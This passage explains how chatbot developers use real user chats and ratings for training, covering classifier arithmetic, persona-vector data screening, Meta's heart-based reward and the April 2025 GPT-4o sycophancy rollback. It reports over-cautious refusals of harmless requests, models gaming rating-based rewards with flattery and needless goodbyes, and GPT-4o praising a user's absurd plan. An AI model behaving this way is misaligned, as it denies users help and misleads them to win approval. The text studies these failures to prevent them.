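Classifiers that look for dangerous content will miss many unnecessary refusals, since neither the request nor the reply contains anything dangerous. People have to look for these refusals, as Meta's paid annotators did. Across 15 versions of Meta's model, false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. But on internal test conversations they rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, which Nie and colleagues attribute to over-cautious safety tuning.

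### What each use teaches

A model learns nothing from a chat that the developer discards. When it gets a similar request after release, it relies on its original training and on habits from ordinary chats, where the right response is nearly always to help. Meta's researchers saw this happen with BlenderBot 3x, which became less safe in hostile conversations until they added examples of how to respond.

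Removing bad examples from one stage of training may not remove the bad behavior. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, a widely used open dataset for post-training. They filtered requests for objectionable fan fiction out of its preference data, but the trained model still became somewhat more likely to write it. They then found many more such examples in the data for the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning.

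Keeping the original answers has the opposite problem. If the model told the tenant how to damage a car, training it to imitate that answer makes it more likely to give it again. Selecting answers that users approved of doesn't prevent this, because users sometimes praise answers to improper requests. Dolci's preference data included pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and after training on these data, models refused fewer harmful requests than before.

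The developer can instead keep the request and write a better answer, which doesn't have to be a flat refusal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes safe completions, a training method used for GPT-5 in which the model gives a partial or general answer and leaves out unsafe detail. A good reply to the tenant would decline to discuss the car and explain how to dispute the deduction from the deposit.

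With a good answer and a bad one to the same request, the developer can train on the contrast. Bhalla and colleagues also tried changing the reward directly:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + λ · s(x, y)

Here r is the original reward for answer y to request x, s measures how strongly the answer expresses a chosen behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the correction. A negative λ discourages the behaviour. Suppose that in the preference data, an answer with harmful instructions has a reward of 2 and a refusal has a reward of 1. If s is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the instructions, then with λ = 2 the refusal scores 3 and the instructions still score 2.

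They compared this with filtering and other methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Filtering could only stop a model from learning the bad habit, whereas a strong enough correction taught the opposite habit. Applying the same correction to the question about mould would teach the model to refuse it, so someone has to check the flags first.

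Sometimes only part of an answer is bad. *DataShield* (2026), a system for screening fine-tuning data, can drop a risky example or exclude only its risky segments from the loss. The second option would keep the rest of a good letter that contains one threatening sentence. It suits faults confined to a few words. Bhalla and colleagues removed individual tokens to suppress traits they had planted in the data, and found this less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which can run through a whole answer.

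Flagged chats can also train the classifier that flagged them, provided a reviewer has confirmed or corrected each flag. The remaining option is to hold them back for testing. OpenAI's system cards include results on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Such a set shows whether a new model still fails on known problems, but it is a poor guide to how often failures will occur, so a developer also needs a representative sample of chats. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases. A representative sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

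### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a developer has a million chats, of which 1% are harmful. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful chats and 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged chats are harmful, and 1,000 harmful chats stay in the training set. In general, if π is the share of chats that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless chats that it flags, the precision is

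πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Harmless chats are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the harmful chats do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point by comparing its detection of rare conversations to a medical test for a rare disease. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter system would miss too many real cases.

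The best threshold depends on what the developer wants to do with the flags. Suppose a stricter setting catches 70% of harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. It would flag 8,980 chats, 78% of them harmful, and miss 3,000 harmful ones. The looser setting is better for choosing answers to imitate, because each bad answer may do damage and losing 2% of the harmless chats matters little. The stricter one is better for choosing negative examples, because the looser one would teach the model to avoid 19,800 harmless chats.

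Human reviewers can correct mistaken flags. At a minute each, reading all 28,800 flagged chats would take 480 hours. Reviewers should also read some of the chats that the classifier passed, to learn what it misses. About one in 971 of those is harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three. That is enough to show that the classifier misses some harmful chats, but too few to show which kinds.

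A developer can also give doubtful chats less weight in training instead of removing them. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes learning a weight for each example. This reduces the damage from misjudging a chat in either direction, but it doesn't help the developer decide how a doubtful request should have been answered.

### Whose harmless chats a filter removes

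The 2% error rate is an average, and the errors may fall mostly on a few groups of users. Suppose a tenth of harmless chats concern sensitive subjects such as crime fiction, drug doses or surviving abuse. If the classifier wrongly flags 11% of these and 1% of the others, the overall rate is still 2%, but the sensitive subjects account for 10,890 of the 19,800 lost chats, or 55%. The next model will then have fewer examples of helping a nurse with a drug dose or a novelist with a murder scene, and may refuse such requests more often. Speakers of some dialects could be affected in the same way if the classifier treats a word they use among friends as an insult.

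Measured error rates vary with the material. Meta's last version still had a false refusal rate of around 20% on internal test conversations, but under 5% on user traffic. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave data-filtering classifiers a mixture of harmless answers, business advice that flattered the user, and deliberately weak answers to coding questions. The classifiers tended to miss the weak coding answers. A developer who tested such a filter only on advice would overestimate how well it protects a coding assistant.

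A developer can measure the classifier's false-alarm rate by having trusted reviewers label a random sample of chats from each language, dialect and major topic, whether or not it flagged them. With 1,000 harmless chats per group and a true false-alarm rate of 2%, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. The developer could then easily detect a group with a rate of 11%, but not one with a rate of 2.5%.

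### What companies disclose about flagged chats

A false alarm can also change how long a company keeps a chat and how it may use the chat. Anthropic normally deletes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same limits to business accounts. The scores can outlast the text by five years, and during that time nobody could reread the chat to check whether the flag was right.

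At Anthropic, a flag also overrides a user's opt-out from training, according to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out*. If the company's classifiers were as accurate as the one in the example, more than two-thirds of the affected users would have written nothing harmful. Anthropic doesn't publish the precision of its flags, so the real share could be much lower or higher. At OpenAI, an opt-out doesn't stop staff from reading a chat to investigate abuse.

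It matters which model trains on flagged chats, because a chatbot trained to imitate text can sometimes repeat a user's words to a stranger, while a classifier only outputs a score. Anthropic's older policy gave Trust and Safety models only as an example of what it might train on these chats, so it didn't rule out others. The newer wording about detecting harmful content could also be read to include chatbots, since a chatbot has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it.

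OpenAI's clearest disclosures are about testing. For the simulations that Williams and colleagues describe, it excluded chats from users who had opted out, employees and business accounts, and it published only aggregate figures. Excluding users who opted out protects them, but it also makes the company's forecasts less informative about how the model behaves with them.

For its AI characters, Meta filtered traffic for safety before annotators saw it and taught safe behaviour mostly from separate data made in-house. This meant fewer people read disturbing or private conversations, but the in-house examples may not resemble what real users write. Meta partly made up for this by using failures in live traffic to build small, targeted training sets.

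### Persona vectors

A safety classifier checks for content that breaks rules, but a chat that breaks none can still teach a model to flatter people or make things up. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that uses "persona vectors" to screen data for such effects before training.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, a researcher collects answers that show the trait and comparable answers that don't, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Text whose activations lie further in the direction of this vector tends to show more of the trait.

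The screen then compares the answer in the training data with the one the model would give by itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write this "projection difference" as

I(x, y) = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here v is the persona vector, y is the training answer to request x, y′ is the model's own answer, and a gives the activations for each answer. Suppose two training answers both score 3.2 for sycophancy. If the model's own answer to the first request scores 0.4, the difference is 2.8, and training on that example would push the model towards flattery. If its own answer to the second scores 3.0, the difference is only 0.2, and training on that example would change the model little because it already answers that way.

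Anthropic's researchers tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M and caught samples that a model acting as judge had missed. The judge assesses whether each answer looks bad, while the projection difference estimates how training on that answer would change a particular model. Whether a chat is harmful can therefore depend on which model is trained on it.

Kowal and colleagues tested the idea independently by fine-tuning small models on four datasets that were half ordinary answers and half bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code, and measuring how "evil" the models became. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the effect, and training on only those examples increased it. The method worked best when the bad data resembled the test questions. It was less reliable when the bad data was mathematical mistakes, which are much less directly connected to an evil character.

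A simpler version leaves out the model's own answer and scores only v · a(x, y). Screening 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with this version and 142 seconds with the projection difference. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates how each example would change the model's weights, took 1,161 seconds. At the same speeds, a million chats would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days, respectively.

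The most practical test used OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, about 2–3% of them toxic. Training a base model on all the English data raised its score on a test of conversation from 38 to 67. Its evil score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that the simpler filter rated safest also scored 67 for conversation, but 0.8 for evil. The full data did only slight harm, so the result may not apply to heavily contaminated logs. It does suggest that a developer can discard a great deal of chat data without losing much conversational ability.

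### Newer ways to screen fine-tuning data

Human reading may not be enough to catch this kind of problem. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading models could reliably recognize training data that would cause unintended behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that leading models were also poor at predicting whether a dataset would make a model deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and guessing scores 0.5. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the problem appears than to one where it doesn't.

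Their own system scored 0.80. One model searches the dataset for suspicious patterns and writes a report, and another rates how strongly those patterns encourage each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then forecasts each kind from its rating, how often it appeared in earlier experiments, and how prone the target model already is to it. Adding these forecasts to a classifier's instructions helped it find more of the bad examples.

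The researchers then filtered 1,000 conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, all of which had already passed OpenAI's check on fine-tuning data. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the filtered data showed less misalignment than those trained on all 1,000 conversations. In open-ended conversations with a simulated user, the improvement was within the margin of error. Deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked about as well, so the filter is not yet a dependable way to choose data.

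A separate system, also called *DataShield* (2026), looks for ordinary-seeming examples that weaken a model's refusals. It saves time by comparing each training answer with the activations at the end of the user's request, so the model doesn't have to generate its own answer. Training two small models on the 1,000 riskiest examples made attacks on them succeed much more often, while training on the 1,000 least risky preserved their safety.

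Developers should apply these screens to the answers they train models to imitate as well as to preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. The researchers also scored the training sets with a sycophancy vector, and for every model the four highest-scoring sets came from supervised fine-tuning. Developers can use these scores to decide which datasets to check first, though a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

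### Chats about suicide and delusions

A filter that treats chats from people in distress like requests for weapons will remove those chats, even though the users haven't broken a rule. The model needs practice with these conversations because a bad reply can do serious harm and they are too rare to appear often in a random sample. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

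At that rate, a million messages would contain about 100 real cases of possible psychosis or mania. The classifier in the earlier example would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 other messages. A model trained to treat every flagged message as an emergency would give crisis advice to more than 200 people who didn't need it for each person who did.

The signs can also be spread over a long conversation. A question about the height of a bridge means something different after an hour of talk about hopelessness. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use these earlier signs. Safe responses increased by 50% in OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so the figures don't show how many unsafe responses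 remained.

For risks that emerge across separate chats, OpenAI has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note about suicidal thoughts could change how the chatbot treats someone in a later, unrelated conversation.

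OpenAI says it uses data from real conversations to learn where risks appear, and works with clinicians on the responses. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers or gave advice. They helped define good responses, such as one that takes a frightened person's feelings seriously without agreeing that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians who wrote answers were responding to real users' messages or invented ones.

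Clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of verdicts. If half of the verdicts would have matched by chance, Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, well below the 0.70 that Liu and colleagues reached when they looked for feedback in chats. A developer should have several clinicians judge each important example, then either leave out the ones they disagree on or train the model on the parts of the answer they all accept.

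Using the original chats carries an unusually high privacy risk. They may include a diagnosis, a family conflict and the name of a hospital, which together are hard to disguise. A person in crisis is also unlikely to be thinking about a training setting they accepted months earlier, and asking for permission in the middle of the conversation could do harm.

Clinicians can avoid most of this by writing new conversations that follow the same course as a real one but change the people, places and events. These invented conversations may be too tidy, since real users hint, joke and change the subject. To find which of these patterns are missing, trained reviewers could compare them with a small set of real chats that only the reviewers can access and whose users have given permission. The developer could then revise the invented conversations and train on those, without putting any user's own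 words in the training set.

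## Turning user ratings into a reward

For ordinary chats, a developer can't ask clinicians to check each answer, but it may have millions of ratings from users. Those ratings apply only to answers users have already read. To train on new answers, the developer needs a reward model that predicts how users would rate them. The chatbot can learn to exploit any mistake in those predictions.

Two teams at Meta built such predictors. Han and colleagues trained Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, directly on predicted hearts. Nie and colleagues, whose models play AI characters, tried to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback and whether users would continue the chat. They decided these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward.

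### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to train on, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Their statistical model controlled for other differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day.

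Users who gave hearts to a share of their first-day replies from the chatbot that was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the share given thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and the same difference for thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means 31.6% stay. The link may not be causal, because people who already like the chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

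### Learning from one heart in a thousand

About 0.1% of replies receive a heart. A million replies chosen at random would contain about 1,000 hearts, and a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. The team therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. At the normal rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts requires about 100 million replies.

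Each example contained the user's latest message, the reply, up to ten earlier turns and a label showing whether the reply received a heart. The team trained a small Llama model on these examples and tested it on 5,000 later conversations. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

Adding so many hearts makes the classifier's predictions far too high for real traffic. If q is the prediction, p the corrected probability, τ the share of hearts in the training set and π their share in real traffic, then

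p / (1 − p) = [ q / (1 − q) ] · [ π / (1 − π) ] / [ τ / (1 − τ) ]

Upsampling multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor for every kind of reply, so dividing the predicted odds by that factor undoes it. With π = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the factor is 111. A prediction of 50% means odds of 1, which become 1/111, or a probability of about 0.9%. A prediction of 90% becomes 7.5%, and one of 10% becomes 0.1%.

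The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a developer who only ranks replies can skip it. It matters for forecasting how many hearts a new model will get and for adding predicted hearts to other scores. When scores are added, a weight of 0.3 has much less effect on numbers that rarely exceed 0.01 than on numbers spread between 0 and 1.

Hearts also come without a second answer for comparison. To measure the effect of this, Han and colleagues randomly discarded one answer from each pair in a public dataset and labeled the other good or bad. A classifier trained on these single answers was 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than a reward model trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

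This test was easier than learning from real hearts. Because the researchers chose at random which answer to keep, every topic had about as many good labels as bad ones. Real users give more hearts in some kinds of chat than in others, so a classifier can predict hearts partly from the kind of chat.

The heart classifier also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals. The researchers used a safety classifier to filter such examples out of the training data, but this helped only marginally, possibly because filtering adds no examples of refusals that users gave hearts to. The researchers left the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the problem. The heart classifier was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

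### Three rewards with separate prompts

The team combined predicted hearts with two rewards based on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used each reward on its own prompts. The helpfulness model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems, the safety model scored answers to hostile prompts, and the heart classifier scored answers to prompts from real users.

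This arrangement comes from Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, another Meta paper. They object to using the same weighted sum of rewards for every prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness might suit everyday questions, for example, but produce a risky answer to a dangerous one. Their method calculates a separate update for each set of prompts and then combines the updates:

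w_(t+1) = w_t + α · Σ ρ_l · g_l(w_t)

Here w_t is the model's weights at step t, α is the step size, g_l is the update from prompt set l, and ρ_l is the importance of that set. Han and colleagues used 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely while limiting how far the model could drift. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or roughly 1.3 million prompts and five million answers.

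### More hearts and more goodbyes

The team then randomly assigned users to one of the three models, with at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the results of this A/B test with measurements of the models' answers.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
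| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter. Adding ten to every score would leave the gaps unchanged but turn the 16% loss into 2%. The 16% loss corresponds to a gap of 0.25, which means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

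Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in roleplay, relationship support and casual companionship. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Models trained on hearts also said goodbye more often. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The model with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In another example, a model trained on hearts answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

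The goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If such replies attract twice as many hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. But the goodbyes show that the model learned a habit that attracts hearts without learning when it is appropriate.

A developer could look for such habits before training by counting common phrases in replies with and without hearts. Nie and colleagues regularly make a similar comparison, tracking features such as length, emojis and stock phrases in the answers their reward models score high or low, and in the trained model's output.

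The evidence for the 9.7% gain is weaker than the published p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the test treats every prompt as independent. Users send many prompts, and some give hearts much more readily than others. Suppose each user sent ten prompts and the correlation between any two of a user's outcomes was 0.05. The margin of error would then be 20% wider and the p-value about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 limit. The 28% gain would easily remain significant. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up each user's activity before calculating the margin of error.

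### How a larger weight reverses a choice

Suppose the tenant with the disputed deposit writes, "I've posted the letter. What happens now?" The model drafts three answers. The first explains how long to wait and what to do if the landlord doesn't reply. The second congratulates the tenant and wishes them luck, but gives only vague advice. The third offers a sentence of encouragement, then most of the practical steps.

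Helpfulness and predicted hearts each range from 0 to 1, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.7. All three answers are equally safe, so safety doesn't affect the choice.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Total with heart weight 0.1 | Total with heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.690 |
| Warm but vague | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.580 | 0.760 |
| Practical and friendly | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.645 | 0.745 |

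Raising the heart weight from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the highest-reward answer from the practical one to the warm but vague one. A weight of 0.2 would favor the friendly practical answer here, but the best weight differs from prompt to prompt, and the developer has to choose a single weight for millions of prompts.

The example simplifies Han and colleagues' system, which uses only one reward for each prompt and so doesn't add scores for a single answer. But training on all the prompts changes the same model, so rewarding warmth more strongly on some of them can also change how it answers the rest.

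### Setting a minimum for helpfulness

Han and colleagues suggest replacing this mixture with a constraint, though they left testing it to future work. Training would still favour answers likely to get hearts, but only among those with a high helpfulness score. In the example, a minimum score of 0.8 excludes the warm but vague answer, however many hearts it might get. Of the two remaining answers, training would favour the friendly practical one because it has more predicted hearts. The researchers expect a helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score when the user is leaving and a low score in the middle of a conversation.

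Xu and colleagues had already developed a training method that can apply such a rule:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. Programs or language models, which the paper calls judges, check each answer against a list of requirements.
3. The method drops every answer that fails a requirement or differs too much from what the starting model would write.
4. It trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer left. If none is left, it uses a stored answer that meets the requirements, or skips the prompt.

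The experiments support the general idea. With a standard reinforcement learning method, coding performance became much worse after enough training, while it kept improving with the methods that used judges. But a judge can test code by running it, whereas a helpfulness constraint depends on another reward model, whose errors training could exploit.

The minimum is also hard to set, because a score of 1.5 might be excellent for one request and poor for another. The developer can instead require each answer to score at least as high as the old model's answer to the same prompt.

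Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, offer a softer version of the same idea. They compare each answer with a reference answer and combine the rewards as

u(x, y) = Σ log σ( r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y_ref) )

where r_i is the reward for quality i and y_ref is an answer that is already good enough. Each term falls steeply when the answer is worse than the reference and levels off when it is better. An answer therefore can't make up for being unhelpful by being extremely warm.

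In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 99% chance on one quality and only 45% on the other. Adding the raw scores gives both answers the same total. Their formula makes the first answer about 1.8 times as likely as the second, if the starting model was equally likely to give either. When they trained a small Google model to be helpful and harmless, their formula gave better results than adding raw scores, whether they let the model drift a little or a lot from the starting model.

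The comparison with a reference answer is essential for hearts, because the logarithm of the predicted probability would not limit the reward on its own. The logarithm levels off only as a heart becomes almost certain. Real probabilities are close to 0.1%, where each doubling adds the same amount to the reward.

### Four biases in predictions of user ratings

Nie and colleagues found four biases in their classifiers that would let a model earn a higher score without giving better answers.

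One problem comes from delayed feedback. Users tend to rate the final answer, not the clarifying question that led to it, so the classifier learns to favour long answers over questions. A model trained on its scores may then write a tenant a letter for the wrong country instead of asking where they live. The coding agent that Jackson and colleagues trained at Cursor instead learned to ask too many questions. In both cases, the reward for asking a question didn't reflect what came later.

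Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when people thank each other and say good night. The classifier can treat these pleasantries as the reason the user was satisfied. Meta AI's goodbyes fit this pattern, which Nie and colleagues connect with the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw an update to GPT-4o. Weighting can correct for which users give ratings, but not for when in a conversation they give them.

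Another bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies with the purpose of the chat. Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of ratings from romantic roleplay, 90% of them positive, and from image requests, 50% of them positive. If it only detects roleplay and scores it higher, it will still rank a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one 74% of the time, counting ties as half, so it would look quite accurate without being able to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

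The heart classifier's 85% may partly come from the same shortcut, since hearts also cluster in a few kinds of chat. A better test would compare replies from chats with the same purpose, or ideally two replies to the same message.

Finally, the classifiers gave too much weight to earlier turns. If the tenant was delighted with the letter, the next reply gets a high predicted rating even if that reply is wrong. Replies to an angry tenant get lower predicted ratings, so one that corrects a mistake very well may score below a mediocre reply in a cheerful chat.

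Earlier turns can affect training even when the reward model ignores them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text the reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier replies in the prompts. A developer may therefore need to clean the prompts as well as correct the reward.

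### What went wrong with version 12

Annotators' judgments can also push training in the wrong direction, as happened with version 12 of Meta's character model. The reward model gave it an unusually high win rate of 70.7% over the previous version on user prompts, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. This reward model was trained on annotators' choices, so its failure is not direct evidence against hearts or thumbs-ups, but the team still became more cautious about user signals.

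After the failure, they set a limit of 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Their results for the versions around the failure suggest that this limit is a rough guide.

| Version | Win rate, prompts from users | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
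| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 exceeded it and did well. Version 11 would also have failed this test. Version 12 stands out more clearly for the 27-point gap between its two win rates. One failure isn't enough to show exactly how large a gap is dangerous, but a model that improves on one set of prompts and gets worse on another deserves a closer look before release.

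### Uses of user ratings, from safest to riskiest

Monitoring is the least risky use of predicted ratings because it doesn't change the model. Han and colleagues had ten earlier models answer the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average predicted chance of a heart and the change in hearts in A/B tests. A developer could use these predictions to stop a release that users are likely to dislike, alongside checks for factual accuracy and safety.

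None of those ten models had trained directly on hearts. For the two models that did, the average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Given the margins of error, the difference could be chance, but predictions often become too high once a model trains on them. Monitoring can have a milder form of this problem. If a company tests 20 candidate models and releases the one with the highest predicted hearts, it selects for whatever inflates the classifier's predictions.

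Ratings can also help a developer choose prompts. If many users give a thumbs-down to the model's letters to landlords, the model may be weak at them, and the developer can add more such requests to training and score the new answers with a different reward. Errors in the ratings then waste some training on the wrong topics, but they don't directly teach the model to flatter users. The main danger is an unbalanced sample, so the developer still needs quotas for different kinds of chat.

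Nie and colleagues used ratings to rank candidate answers for the fine-tuning set, which affects what the model learns to say. Of the five signals they tried, they kept the predicted thumbs-up and the prediction that the user would continue the chat. They used these alongside the reward model trained on annotators' choices.

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes some of the biases. All the candidates share the chat's purpose and earlier turns, so a classifier that used only those would score them equally. The comparison doesn't remove the classifier's bias toward goodbyes over questions, because some candidates say goodbye and others ask something. The biases it does remove can return if the developer keeps only answers above a fixed score, since answers from chats with generous raters will pass more often.

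Ranking also limits how far a single round can change the model, because choosing the best of four answers can make any particular answer at most four times as likely. If the model learned to imitate the chosen answers perfectly, ten rounds would raise that limit to 4^10, or about a million times as likely. Han and colleagues' direct reward worked by repeatedly choosing the best of four answers, each time from a model that earlier choices had already changed. The risk therefore depends as much on how often the developer repeats the selection as on which method they use.

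Using ratings directly as a reward is the riskiest way to use them, because training can keep pushing the model towards any mistake that raises its score. Penalties for drift, a minimum level of helpfulness and early stopping reduce this risk, but the developer has to notice a mistake to remove it.

### The case for training directly on ratings

The best argument for accepting this risk is that annotators may not share users' priorities, as Han and colleagues point out. Someone who talks to Meta AI after a lonely day may value encouragement more than an annotator with a checklist does. A reward based only on annotators' judgments would train the model to offer less of it.

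This argument also casts doubt on the evidence against hearts. The 16% loss of helpfulness was measured with a reward model trained on annotators' choices. If annotators undervalue warmth, part of the loss may reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users.

Some of the damage can't be a matter of taste, because nobody who greets a chatbot wants it to say goodbye. The heart classifier's trouble with facts is also serious, because users can't reliably reward accuracy when they don't know whether an answer is true. Hearts come from real users, but only 1 reply in 1,000 gets one, so training on them could replace annotators' priorities with those of a small and unusually expressive group.

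The link between hearts and retention gives little support either. Han and colleagues published A/B results for hearts but not for retention. In their earlier analysis, a ten-percentage-point increase in hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of a user staying. A 28% gain raises the share of replies with hearts by only 0.028 points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused users to stay, that would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

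Jackson and colleagues make a different argument for direct reward. Simulated users never behave exactly like real ones, so training on real reactions removes a source of error. The group also expects real users to expose reward hacking, so that each failed trick shows the developers a flaw to fix. But Meta AI's total hearts rose while unnecessary goodbyes became more common, so the team couldn't detect the problem from the number it was trying to raise. The researchers found it by reading replies.

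A compromise is to have annotators use the product as ordinary users would. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes doing this for the company's role-playing app, Talkie. MiniMax found that training on raw likes or time spent in a chat made its models favour extreme, low-quality content or become bland. It now collects signals from a large team of annotators who chat with the released models inside the app.

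Before training, MiniMax adjusts for differences in how active the annotators are and how they chat. It then discards any example that scores well with them but falls below a basic quality standard, such as a broken reply that someone found funny. This resembles a helpfulness constraint, except that it applies to the training data instead of the model's new answers. The company also stops training when replies start to become too similar, which often happens by the second pass through the data. It gives no figures for how much any of these steps helps.

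People paid to chat may still want different things from users, so this approach narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of real users about an answer some days later. By then the tenant would know whether the landlord had returned the £900, which they couldn't have known when they gave a heart minutes after the letter.

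## Testing whether the new model flatters or manipulates its users

Users who enjoy flattery rate it highly, so a developer can't rely on their ratings to find out whether a new model flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

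### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a case that Willison (2025) highlighted, ChatGPT described a Reddit user's plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and advised them to invest $30,000 in it.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took roughly 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

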